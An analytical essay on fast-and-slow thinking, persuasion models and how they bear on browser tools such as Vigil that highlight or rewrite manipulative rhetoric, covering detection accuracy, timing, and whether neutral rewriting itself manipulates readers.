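# Fast and slow thinking as a basis for tools against manipulative persuasion

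## Fast and slow thinking, and how persuasion research uses the distinction

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Psychologists have worked with versions of this distinction since the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Some designers of tools against manipulative persuasion now build on it. Manipulation here means influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, usually covertly, whereas other persuasion offers reasons. The designers argue that rhetorical cues, such as loaded wording or an appeal to authority, affect readers quickly and with little thought, so a warning should reach readers before they begin to weigh whether the claim is true.

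The argument draws on two bodies of work that developed largely separately. Kahneman's account comes from the study of judgement and decision-making, where the standard examples are puzzles with a right answer. Around 1980, psychologists who study persuasion built their own two-part models, for messages about questions that often have no right answer. The differences matter to the designers, though people tend to treat all of this work as a single theory.

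### The two systems and the bat-and-ball problem

In *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine excerpt of his book's opening chapter, Kahneman describes System 1 as thinking that "operates automatically and quickly, with little or no effort", while System 2 is effortful. People use System 1 to hear hostility in a voice or complete the phrase "bread and ...", and System 2 to multiply 17 by 24 or fill in a tax form. The System 2 tasks all need attention, and people do them worse, or fail at them, when distracted. A driver can chat on an empty road but cannot work out 17 × 24 while turning into dense traffic. The two can be more plainly called the fast system and the slow system, and deliberation means using the slow system on a question.

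In the best-known illustration, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who first discussed the bat-and-ball problem, thought the wrong answer was tempting because the sum "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents" (quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, 2018). *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes the error as solving the wrong equation. People in effect solve 1.00 + *x* = 1.10, as if the bat cost a dollar, instead of 1.00 + 2*x* = 1.10.

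On the two-system account, the fast system supplies "10 cents" and the slow system is supposed to check it. The check is easy, since $1.00 minus 10 cents is 90 cents, and on this view people who answer 10 cents skipped it rather than got it wrong. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Most wrong answers are 10 cents. In the margins of the answer sheets, people often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 percent. And people do much better when the numbers don't suggest an obvious way to split the total, as when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

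Kahneman's account of how the two systems interact explains why so few people check their answers. Both systems are active whenever a person is awake. The fast system continuously produces impressions and inclinations, and the slow system, which normally makes little effort, accepts most of them unchanged, turning impressions into beliefs. People think harder when no quick answer comes to mind, as with 17 × 24, when something surprises them, or when they notice that they are about to make a mistake. The bat-and-ball problem triggers none of these responses because an answer comes to mind quickly and nothing about it seems wrong.

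Kahneman took the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from a 2000 paper by Keith Stanovich and Richard West. The theories are older. Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace dual-process accounts of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s and remark that social psychology has produced the most names for the two sides. Under the heading "Useful fictions", Kahneman calls the systems "fictitious characters". He writes that they are not systems in the ordinary sense of entities with interacting parts, and that neither has a home in any one part of the brain. He describes them as agents because readers follow stories about agents easily. When he says that System 2 calculates products, this is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, should not be done in heavy traffic and goes with dilated pupils.

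Taken at his word, then, the statement that a slogan "works on System 1" names no mechanism. It says that the slogan sways people with little effort on their part, and it implies that the slogan would go on swaying them, perhaps more strongly, if something stopped them from concentrating. That is at least a claim one can test. (Some psychologists object to the division itself, even as shorthand.)

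Kahneman was not hopeful about getting rid of intuitive errors. He compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the fins at their ends. A person who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the only defence is to recognise the fins and distrust the impression. He gives a parallel example of a psychotherapy lecturer who warned his students about patients who describe a string of therapists who failed them and are sure that the new one will understand. The lecturer expected the students to feel sympathy, and he taught them to treat that feeling, in combination with that history, as a danger sign. Kahneman considers constant vigilance impractical and impossibly tedious. He recommends learning which situations breed mistakes and trying harder in those when the stakes are high. A tool that marks suspect passages helps readers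 recognise such situations, but they still have to make the extra effort themselves.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Persuasion researchers developed a two-part model to solve a different problem. By the 1970s they had run many experiments but found few consistent patterns. Nearly every variable they studied raised persuasion in some situations, lowered it in others and made no difference elsewhere, as Richard Petty and John Cacioppo recall in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Even expert speakers were sometimes less persuasive than non-experts. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that a variable's effect depends on how much the audience is thinking about the issue.

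Their term for such thinking is elaboration, "the extent to which a person carefully thinks about issue-relevant information". It ranges from none at all to a complete examination of every argument. When elaboration is high, attitudes change by the central route, through the person's own assessment of the merits. When it is low, they change by the peripheral route, through a cue that lets the person skip that assessment, such as an attractive speaker, an expert's name or a pleasant tune. If the Treasury Secretary proposes raising taxes, one citizen might go to the library, consult tax attorneys and rework his own return under the new rules, while another might favour the plan because he trusts the Secretary.

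Where a person falls on the scale depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the subject is personally relevant, when they are responsible for the outcome, or when they generally enjoy thinking. Knowledge of the subject raises ability, while distraction or an obscure text lowers it. The model's central prediction is that as motivation or ability falls, the quality of the arguments matters less and peripheral cues matter more. The reverse happens as scrutiny rises. A reader who cares a great deal but cannot follow the argument relies on cues, and so does one who could follow it easily but is not interested. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitude changes made by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and influence behaviour more.

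The trade-off also gives researchers a way to measure how much people think about a message. They write a strong and a weak version of the same message and compare their effects. If both persuade equally well, the audience has not examined the arguments; the wider the gap, the more people have thought about them. By the same logic, distraction should make a strong message less persuasive, because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and a weak message more persuasive, because it interrupts objections. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) cite a 1976 experiment as evidence of this pattern.

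In this model, the text alone does little to determine what counts as a cue, which matters for software meant to pick out rhetorical cues. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in a mountain landscape above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For a smoker over fifty who worries about tar, the reasons may be arguments. For a teenage smoker who wants to look rugged, the riders may be the real argument. For a teenager who does not smoke, the list may be only a cue, because its length suggests that the brand must have something to it. Petty and Briñol make the same point about speakers. An attractive face is a peripheral cue in most advertisements, but it may count as evidence in one for a beauty product.

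### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed the other model in her doctoral research. Systematic processing means trying to understand and judge all the available information. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule of thumb, or heuristic, to something easily noticed. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness" as examples of heuristics. Chaiken's model makes a similar prediction to Petty and Cacioppo's. When motivation or ability is low, people rely on the speaker's credentials or the audience's applause and give less attention to the content of the arguments.

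The founding experiment, reported in Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, tested such a prediction by presenting 207 students with an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should change to trimesters. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, and he gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a stake in their opinion, while the others expected to discuss a different topic. Students with a stake changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of whether the administrator was likable. The other students were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments. A follow-up phone call about ten days later,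 presented as a campus survey, also supported Chaiken's expectation that opinions based on content would last better.

Researchers in the same tradition have classed the number of arguments in a message both as content and as a heuristic cue. Chaiken treated it as content, and in her data only the involved students responded to it. But Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it among the easily noticed cues that trigger heuristics, and Petty and Briñol say that unmotivated people may simply count the arguments and agree more when there are more of them.

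In Chaiken's model, two principles determine how much effort people put into thinking. The least effort principle is that people prefer the mode that takes less effort, other things being equal. The sufficiency principle is that they keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be. A gap between actual and desired confidence therefore drives systematic processing. One can widen that gap by making people less sure, as a warning beside a paragraph presumably would, or by giving them a reason to want to be surer. In an experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, people with an important task processed a message systematically whether or not it matched what they had reason to expect, whereas people with an unimportant task did so only when it did not match.

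People can also use both modes at once. A heuristic may add to the effect of the arguments, careful reading may weaken the heuristic's effect, or the heuristic may bias the careful reading. Petty and Briñol describe an example of this bias from Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994). When people thought hard about an ambiguous message, an expert source changed the thoughts they had about it.

Later versions of the model no longer assume that people always want the truth. People may also want to protect an existing opinion (defence motivation) or get along with others (impression motivation), and either motive can influence both modes of thinking. Someone defending a view may rely on the rule "experts know best" when an expert agrees with her, and on "outgroup sources can't be trusted" when he doesn't. If she has time and energy, she will also reason carefully but selectively, usually believing that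 she is being open-minded.

### Where the persuasion models differ from Kahneman's

Writers routinely treat the three accounts as one. In the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Dual Processing Models*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook, Jeremy Rose lists peripheral processing, heuristics and System 1 under "Simple" and their opposites under "Complex", though he allows that the scholars themselves would explain how the models differ. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* favors Chaiken's terms for Kahneman's distinction and calls Petty and Cacioppo's model very similar to hers. The accounts do resemble one another. In *Central and Peripheral Routes*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) noted a similarity between their own two routes and the distinction between controlled and automatic processing.

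Three years later, though, Petty and Cacioppo explained why the two distinctions are "not synonymous". Theirs depends on what a person is thinking about. A student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice exam might reason that "a" is rarely the right answer and that "c" has come up twice already, and so try "b". This is deliberate and may take effort, but none of it goes into the exam question, so he is on the peripheral route. The same is true of a listener who works out that a speaker is arguing against his own interests and must therefore be honest. In Kahneman's terms, both are using the slow system.

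Chaiken's model similarly allows for deliberation, since people can apply a heuristic knowingly. A patient may decide, after some thought, that she had better trust the specialist on this subject. Neither persuasion model is therefore enough to support the designers' argument. If an experiment showed that an appeal to authority sways people who have not weighed the arguments, it would show that the appeal worked as a peripheral cue or through a heuristic. It would not show that the appeal worked fast, automatically, or before any deliberation began.

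The models also differ on what slow thinking is for. In Kahneman's account, when something is wrong, slow thinking typically overrules a bad impression. Neither persuasion model gives it such a corrective role. Petty and Cacioppo hold that elaboration can be relatively objective or relatively biased, and that someone who tries to be objective may still fail to reach the truth. Chaiken came to stress that both modes serve the wish to be accurate, so neither should be singled out as rational or irrational. The models set out to explain different things, too. Petty and Cacioppo define an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue. A reader may come to like a policy more without forming a view on whether a particular sentence about it is true, so applying evidence about liking to belief requires further argument. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who think one route would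 be enough, note that the persuasion models both claim that the two modes differ in kind.

### Four ways to limit or measure deliberation

To test whether deliberation protects people from a cue, experimenters have to prevent deliberation, measure people's responses before and after it, or compare people who deliberate more with people who deliberate less. The simplest method is a deadline. Franiatte and colleagues gave people 3 seconds to answer a short probability problem and 8 seconds for problems of the bat-and-ball type, limits they took from earlier tests of how long people need to read and click. If a cue has a stronger effect under such a deadline, then time to think normally weakens it. But a deadline cuts reading time as well as thinking time. Hurried readers of a long persuasive text may take in the headline and the author's title but never reach the arguments, and the title will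 then seem powerful because they had no arguments to weigh against it. A quick answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't deliberate, since some people deliberate quickly.

Cognitive load occupies people's attention with a second task but doesn't limit their time. In the experiments by Franiatte and colleagues, people saw four dots in a grid of nine squares for two seconds, remembered the pattern while they answered, and then picked it out from four candidates. Kahneman describes the slow system as needing attention, so a competing task should disrupt it. If a cue still has an effect under load, it probably needs little attention. This evidence is weaker when the load is light, because people may still have enough attention to deliberate. Under a heavy load, people can miss the cue altogether. Kahneman cites a film in which a woman in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game, and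 about half of the viewers who are busy counting passes do not see her. An experimenter who finds no effect of a cue under load therefore needs to check that people noticed it. People who got the dot pattern wrong may have been thinking about the problem instead, so Franiatte and colleagues discarded those trials, just under a tenth of the ones in which people had met the deadline.

In the two-response method, people first give the answer that comes to mind, under both a deadline and cognitive load. They then see the same problem again and take as long as they like. Each trial ends in one of four patterns: wrong twice, right twice, corrected from wrong to right, or changed from right to wrong. The experimenter can see how often a given person's second thoughts changed the answer and in which direction, which they could not learn by comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one. Control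 problems are used to check for guessing. One problem of the bat-and-ball type states that a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 *more* adults than children. The tempting answer is 40 children, but the right answer is 20. The control version states that there are 100 adults, so 40 is correct. People got about nine in ten of the control problems right even on the hurried first attempt, so they were reading the problems and not clicking at random.

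The method shows less clearly why an answer stays the same. Someone who is wrong twice may not have thought again, or may have used the extra time to find reasons for the first answer. Committing to an answer on the screen may also make people reluctant to change it. Critics of the two-system picture emphasize correct first answers, which may reflect sound intuition or just memory of the problem. In the study by Franiatte and colleagues, 64.6 percent of the participants had seen the original bat-and-ball problem before, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

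Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, which does not interfere with people's thinking, consists of the bat and ball problem and two others that also have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, and the right one is 5. The other asks how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The tempting answer is 24 days, and the right one is 47. Of the 3,428 people who took the test in his 35 studies, most of them students, a third got nothing right and 17 percent got all three. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, by Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), recommends the test as a measure of miserly processing, the habit of settling for whatever answer takes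 the least effort, because it records what people do rather than what they report about themselves.

A correlation between high scores and resistance to some piece of rhetoric would fit the idea that reflection protects people, but it would not establish it, because high scorers differ from other people in other ways. The problems require some skill with numbers as well as the inclination to check. Mean scores in Frederick's samples ranged from 0.57 out of 3 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and those two student bodies differ in more than their willingness to reflect. The test also doesn't measure whether a person was reflecting while reading a given message, or show whether a low scorer would resist the rhetoric if a tool got that person to stop and think.

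## The case for flagging rhetoric before readers judge truth

Kang, Noels and De Bie (2026) argue in *Vigil* that protection against manipulation should begin before a reader considers whether a claim is true. Their browser extension, also called Vigil, marks manipulative wording in social media posts and news articles as people read them.

Vigil, short for "virtual guardian angel", comes out of VIGILIA, a project that the European Research Council funds. According to CORDIS's *Battling cognitive biases in the post-truth era*, the project's entry in the European Union's research database, the researchers hypothesize that people will soon be unable to tell fact from fiction except on trivial questions. They blame people's dependence on mental shortcuts and expect generative AI to make the problem worse. They plan guardian angels for news readers, journalists, scientists and politicians, and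 want to study how biases affect trust between people and polarization in society. Vigil covers a small part of this plan, since it deals only with the wording of the text one reader is looking at.

Kang and colleagues sort existing tools by whether they assess who is speaking or what is said. NewsGuard and Ground News rate sources, while ClaimBuster picks out factual claims and Perspective API scores posts for toxicity. Fact-checks and source ratings help readers decide whether to believe something, which is a task for the slow system. Vigil is meant for an earlier step, when the presentation sways the reader. Kang and colleagues call a piece of text that does this a cognitive bias trigger, because they think it activates a particular bias.

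In an invented example, a shopkeeper posts: "Our spineless council is about to butcher Mill Road. 40 parking spaces gone for a bus lane nobody wants. A leading transport expert calls it a death sentence for our shops." If the council does plan to replace 40 spaces with a bus lane, and the expert did say this, a fact-checker would find little to correct, except perhaps "nobody wants". No rating service covers the shopkeeper, either. A reader may still end up opposing the bus lane without asking how many of the shops' customers arrive by car.

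### The four premises

Kang and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. Rhetorical cues persuade through the fast system.
2. They do so before the reader evaluates whether the claim is true.
3. Deliberation, once engaged, corrects the error.
4. A tool can engage deliberation in time.

The argument is strongest when combined with Kahneman's account of why people fail to check their intuitions. The word "butcher", like the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, doesn't prompt people to check it. It is easy to understand, and the anger it arouses seems to be a reaction to the council rather than to the word. Highlighting the word would provide the missing prompt. Kahneman thought constant vigilance too tedious for people, but software can check every post.

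The first premise is that rhetorical cues work through automatic thinking. Kang and colleagues write, for example, that loaded language exploits the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the feeling it arouses, and that repetition exploits the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find repeated statements truer. If cues do work this way, a reader's intention to judge fairly is a weak defence, because the automatic mode of thinking is "not under voluntary control", according to the introduction to the excerpt from Kahneman.

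Under the second premise, people react emotionally before they judge truth, which is why flags on rhetoric take priority over fact-checks. If people instead did both at once as they read, the word "butcher" might still sway them, but a fact-check beside the post could have an equal chance to influence them, and there would be no earlier step for a tool to protect.

Much practical advice on decision-making assumes the third premise. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the US National Academies, tells readers to "intentionally rev up System 2" so that System 1 does not lead them to a biased decision. It also gives them questions to ask, such as whether the situation is new and how bad the consequences of a wrong intuition would be. A reader who merely slows down over the Mill Road post has no such questions and might use the time to think of more reasons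 to dislike the council.

The fourth premise, a practical one, is that a flag will appear early enough, that the reader will notice it, and that it will lead her to think about the post and not just the flag. ClarifAI, an earlier tool that flags propaganda, relies on the same assumption.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But Vigil could still be useful even if the argument fails, because some of its functions depend on fewer premises than others.

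### From propaganda techniques to biases

Vigil starts from 14 propaganda techniques rather than a list of biases. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) defined these techniques in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* for a competition in which teams wrote software to find propaganda in news articles. Kang and colleagues then match each technique to the bias they think it exploits.

| Technique | What the writer does |
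|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force |
| Name calling or labelling | Gives the target a label the audience hates or loves |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until people accept it |
| Exaggeration or minimization | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Makes people afraid of the alternative |
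| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling |
| Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several |
| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase |
| Appeal to authority | Rests a claim on an authority's support alone |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Shuts down discussion with a stock phrase |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | Draws attention away from the actual argument |
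| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | Points to who else likes or dislikes the idea |

Da San Martino and colleagues kept only techniques that a person can judge from the text without looking anything up, so software could flag a technique first and leave someone else to check the facts. But judging a technique sometimes requires facts too. One of their examples of minimization is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low", and a reader would need to know the actual risk to tell whether he was playing it down.

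The list also mixes different kinds of influence. Da San Martino and colleagues say the techniques range from playing on emotions to logical fallacies. A word like "butcher" could plausibly work on a reader who is barely paying attention. But a straw man, which replaces an opponent's position with a weaker one and then refutes it, gives the reader an argument to follow. Matching the straw man to a bias in a table is not enough to show that it works through the fast system.

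*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026), a later study from the same university, gives a reason to doubt the matching. Two trained annotators marked nine bias triggers directly in 50 English news articles. Of these articles, 32 already had labels for persuasion techniques from a successor to the 2020 competition, and the two sets of labels agreed poorly. Only three of the twelve articles with a trigger for authority bias also had the label "appeal to authority". Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.05 and 0.24 for five of the six pairs compared, and 0.44 for the sixth, negativity bias and appeals to fear.

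They attribute the differences to their definitions. In their codebook, an expert's name is a trigger only when it is used in place of evidence, and a claim counts as repeated even when the writer rewords it. A program that finds propaganda techniques well may therefore be poor at finding bias triggers, though Vigil presents detecting propaganda techniques as detecting bias triggers.

### The Mill Road post in Vigil

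As the reader scrolls, a browser side panel tracks the post on the screen. When she reaches the Mill Road post, she can click "Analyze" and the extension sends the text to a detector, which returns the type, severity and exact words of each trigger it finds, with an explanation.

The reader chooses the detector in the settings. The simplest one matches fixed patterns of words. The others are language models, which can run inside the browser, elsewhere on her computer, or on a company's servers. The pattern matcher and the in-browser model send nothing over the network, so they don't reveal what she reads to anyone else. A separate plug-in looks for moralizing language in English and German.

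Vigil might highlight "butcher" as loaded language, "spineless" as name calling and "a leading transport expert" as an appeal to authority. If she hovers over a highlight, a short note appears, and the side panel gives the details. She can then leave the post alone, hide it, ask for alternatives or click "Rewrite". A rewrite might read: "The council plans to replace 40 parking spaces on Mill Road with a bus lane. The plan is unpopular, and a transport expert expects it to do serious harm to local shops." The rewrite replaces the original text on the page, and clicking "Restore Original" undoes this.

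There is also an auto-analyze mode, which processes every post that comes into view and obscures it until the analysis is done.

Highlighting, rewriting and hiding rhetoric depend on different assumptions. A highlight with an explanation helps only if the reader deliberates and deliberation corrects the error. Rewriting and hiding remove the cue, so they could protect someone who never stops to think, provided the cue is persuasive and the reader has not already absorbed it. Experiments showing that reflection rarely undoes the effect of rhetoric would weaken the case for highlights but, if anything, strengthen the case for rewriting.

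### What the detection scores mean for a reader

To measure how well Vigil finds propaganda techniques, Kang and colleagues used a test from Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023), in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*. The model reads a whole article and lists the techniques in it, and the testers compare its list with the labels of professional annotators. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's labels that match the annotators'. Recall (*R*) is the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

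F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The micro-F1 score does this for all articles and techniques pooled together. With a basic prompt, Kang and colleagues got a micro-F1 of 0.581 from GPT-4o, the same as Sprenkamp and colleagues had got from GPT-4. For the working version of Vigil they chose a more cautious prompt, which raised precision to 0.626 and brought the micro-F1 down to 0.533. Solving the formula for recall gives

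*R* = F1 × *P* / (2*P* − F1) = (0.533 × 0.626) / (1.252 − 0.533) ≈ 0.46.

Suppose the annotators assigned 100 labels across a set of articles, each marking one technique in one article. The working version of Vigil would find about 46 of them and add about 28 that the annotators did not assign. GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which had a precision of 0.529 and a recall of 0.645, would find about 65 and add about 58.

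Kang and colleagues favoured precision, which makes sense for a tool that interrupts people. Vigil's labels are right about five times in eight, but a reader can conclude almost nothing from the lack of a label and would often be wrong to treat an unmarked article as clean. Kang and colleagues describe Vigil's detection as state of the art, but Sprenkamp and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.634 for an older model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

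The test also ignores where in the article the technique occurs, which is a weakness because Vigil shows its users highlighted sentences. A model that correctly reports loaded language somewhere in an article gets full credit even if it would have highlighted the wrong sentence. Fettach and De Bie tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, separately on identifying which triggers an article contained and on locating them. Given ten worked examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on identification, not far below the 0.75 that the two human annotators scored against each other. On location, the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50.

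Two trained people who had read the same codebook and completed two practice rounds often disagreed about which words carried a trigger. Some of the errors counted against the software are therefore cases where careful readers disagree.

The models marked some biases in too many articles. On average, they marked negativity bias in 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the agreed labels, and authority bias in 30, compared with 19. Fettach and De Bie looked at the passages the models had marked for these two biases and for declinism (presenting the past as better than it was). Only 9 percent matched a passage in the agreed labels, and about 61 percent fell on text with no agreed trigger of any kind. Many of these passages contained a superficial sign of the bias, such as a negative word or an expert's title. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked authority bias in a sentence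 that attributed a fact to a public health agency.

It is fair to flag the expert in the Mill Road post, because the post gives no evidence for her forecast. But a newspaper article might quote her in the same words and then report a survey of the shops' customers. A model that flags the phrase "leading transport expert" would flag both. Readers who saw many such flags could learn to distrust sourcing, even though it is good journalistic practice.

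Fettach and De Bie gave the models one-line definitions and did not turn on any reasoning mode, whereas the annotators had the full codebook. Better instructions or newer models may close much of the gap. But even perfect detection would produce too many flags. In the data from Da San Martino and colleagues, annotators marked 8,981 passages in 536 articles, about 17 per article, or one for every 52 words. Loaded language was by far the most common technique. A browser that marked every instance would leave marks throughout many news pages, and readers would soon stop being surprised by them.

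### Whether the flag arrives in time

By default, Vigil analyses a post only after the reader clicks "Analyze", which she is unlikely to do before seeing the post. On the designers' own theory, the rhetoric has by then already acted on her fast system, so the analysis comes too late and can only correct the effect afterwards, much as a fact-check does.

Requiring a click also selects the wrong people. Someone who clicks presumably suspects something, so her slow system is already at work. According to the theory, the readers most at risk are those to whom the post seems fine, and they have no reason to ask for an analysis.

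Highlights also take time to appear. Kang and colleagues report median times of 3.4 seconds for a small model in the browser (Llama 3.2 1B) and 3.9 seconds for a model in the cloud (gpt-4o-mini). The detection scores came from a third model, GPT-4o, so the published accuracy and speed describe different set-ups. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes a similar tool, assumes in a cost estimate that people take two minutes to read 20 sentences, or six seconds a sentence. At that pace, a reader of the Mill Road post would have passed "spineless" and be about to reach "butcher" when the cloud model's highlights arrived, even if the model started work as soon as the post appeared. People can also form a first judgement in less time than either model takes, as they did under Franiatte and colleagues' 3-second deadline.

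Pattern matching takes 0.03 milliseconds, which is faster than any reader. It can match "butcher" against a word list, but it cannot tell whether an article gives evidence to support the expert it cites. It is the fastest of the detectors and the least able to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary phrase.

The auto-analyze mode solves the timing problem because the reader sees nothing until the analysis is finished. It also does not rely on her suspecting manipulation. It is the only version of Vigil that fully fits the theory. However, she has to wait three or four seconds at each new post. At 3.9 seconds per post, she would wait six and a half minutes over 100 new posts. Vigil stores its results, but that only helps with posts she has already seen.

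Even when a highlight appears in time, the note explaining it takes effort to read, and a reader who is not inclined to examine the post may not examine the note either. A defender of the design can answer that readers notice the colour without effort, and the note then gives their slow system something to work with. This fits Kahneman's own advice.

But readers may judge a post by its highlighting without checking its claims. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, a highlight can itself be a peripheral cue, a simple sign that the post is not to be trusted. A reader who dismissed the bus lane story because it was covered in orange would still be relying on a shortcut, and she would be wrong about the 40 parking spaces.

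### Whether neutral rewriting is itself manipulation

Rewriting avoids these difficulties, but a program that changes what people read in order to change how they react looks a lot like the manipulation it is meant to prevent.

Part of the objection is that rewriting loses information. Kang and colleagues call the rewritten text "neutralized but semantically equivalent". In the Mill Road example, however, the rewrite drops the accusation that the council is spineless, an opinion the shopkeeper meant to express. It also hides how angry the shopkeeper is, which readers can use to judge how far to trust the rest. And it turns "a bus lane nobody wants", an obvious exaggeration, into "the plan is unpopular", which sounds like a finding but has no better evidence behind it. The National Academies' guide advises people with a strong emotion to ask whether it is "guiding me to something important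 missing from the data", but someone who sees only the calm version has no reason to ask.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this kind of rewriting on readers. They had a language model, o3-mini, reduce the partisanship of ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster. In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones. It changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act", which was less accurate because the story was about an executive order. Conservative raters who compared the original and rewritten versions side by side said in 24 percent of their judgements that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed.

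In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences, and the figure rose to 38 percent. The model changed the headline's claim that Trump's action was a licence to discriminate into a report that it was "viewed as permitting discrimination". The instructions in both experiments prohibited adding, deleting or reordering facts. The raters may have counted some changes of tone as changes of fact, and on average they rated the pairs closer to "identical" than "completely different" in meaning. A newer model might also do better. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a model can remove rhetoric without changing anything else.

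Swapping words made no detectable difference to how 176 Republicans judged the headlines, but the deeper rewriting raised conservatives' trust in the headlines by 0.37 of a point on a seven-point scale and liberals' trust by 0.16. Feroz and Kunst wanted readers to be more open to the other side, and they succeeded. But the reporting behind the headlines was no better. The same treatment might well make a false story more trusted too, and a tool that rewrites posts without checking them could not prevent that.

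The other part of the objection is about covert influence. In the second experiment, Feroz and Kunst told the model to use "a conservative communication style", so the supposedly neutral version was written for a particular audience. Readers would not easily have noticed, since other conservative raters who saw single headlines thought the original and rewritten ones about equally likely to appear in a news feed. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a research browser extension that goes further, replacing the title, text, image and comments of a Reddit post while leaving the web address and the rest of the page unchanged. This is technically close to what Vigil does when it rewrites a post, and someone who controlled the instructions could use the technique to push people in any direction.

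Kang and colleagues reply that the user stays in control because she asks for the rewrite and can undo it with one click. The original remains online for everyone else, so nobody has censored the shopkeeper. The code is also open to inspection. This answers the charge of covertness well, at least for someone who installed the extension herself and knows what the button does.

An undo button is a weaker answer to the objection that rewriting loses information. To see what changed, readers have to restore the original and compare the two versions from memory, which they have little reason to do if the rewrite reads smoothly. The raters in Feroz and Kunst's study had both versions in front of them when they noticed the altered facts. Showing the two side by side would address the objection better, but it would also put the rhetoric back on the screen.

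### No trial with readers yet

Kang and colleagues left user studies to future work. Their paper reports how often the software agrees with annotators and how quickly it runs, but not whether it makes users harder to manipulate. In October 2026 Fettach and De Bie still listed tests on readers among the next steps. They add that their annotators marked passages likely to trigger a bias in a generic reader, and that the actual effect depends on what a particular person knows and believes. So the work from Ghent does not yet provide direct evidence for or against any of the first three premises.

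Simulated readers are quick and cheap, but Feroz and Kunst's results suggest that they can't reliably fill this gap. They had six language models answer as the experiment's participants, matching their ages, genders and attitudes. All six predicted that swapping the charged words would make the headlines seem less biased and more trustworthy, but the human participants had shown no significant change. A developer who relied on the simulation would have shipped a feature with no significant effect on either judgment. The models apparently gave individual words more weight than people do, which is the mistake that a tool for flagging loaded language most needs to avoid.

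### Similar flags without the two systems

Kang and colleagues call Vigil the first browser extension to detect and mitigate cognitive bias triggers in real time. It may be the first to combine these features, but earlier extensions based on other theories had already put similar flags on web pages. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents one that highlights fallacious passages, suggests searches to probe them and offers questions to think about. It draws on argumentation theory, the study of what makes an argument good or bad. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension that highlights sentences in news articles that may contain a fallacy and explains why. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) presents one based on inoculation, the idea that people resist a manipulative technique better once they have learned about it. This extension shows a question beside the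 suspect passage without hinting at the answer.

The proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closest to Vigil in what the reader would see. Forethought uses a similar image, an "epistemic guardian angel" that people might adopt as they adopt antivirus software. In December 2025 it sketched "rhetoric highlighting", in which an AI system would underline minor problems and colour more serious ones by type. Readers could hover over a mark for a one-line explanation, click for the sources, or switch off categories they did not care about.

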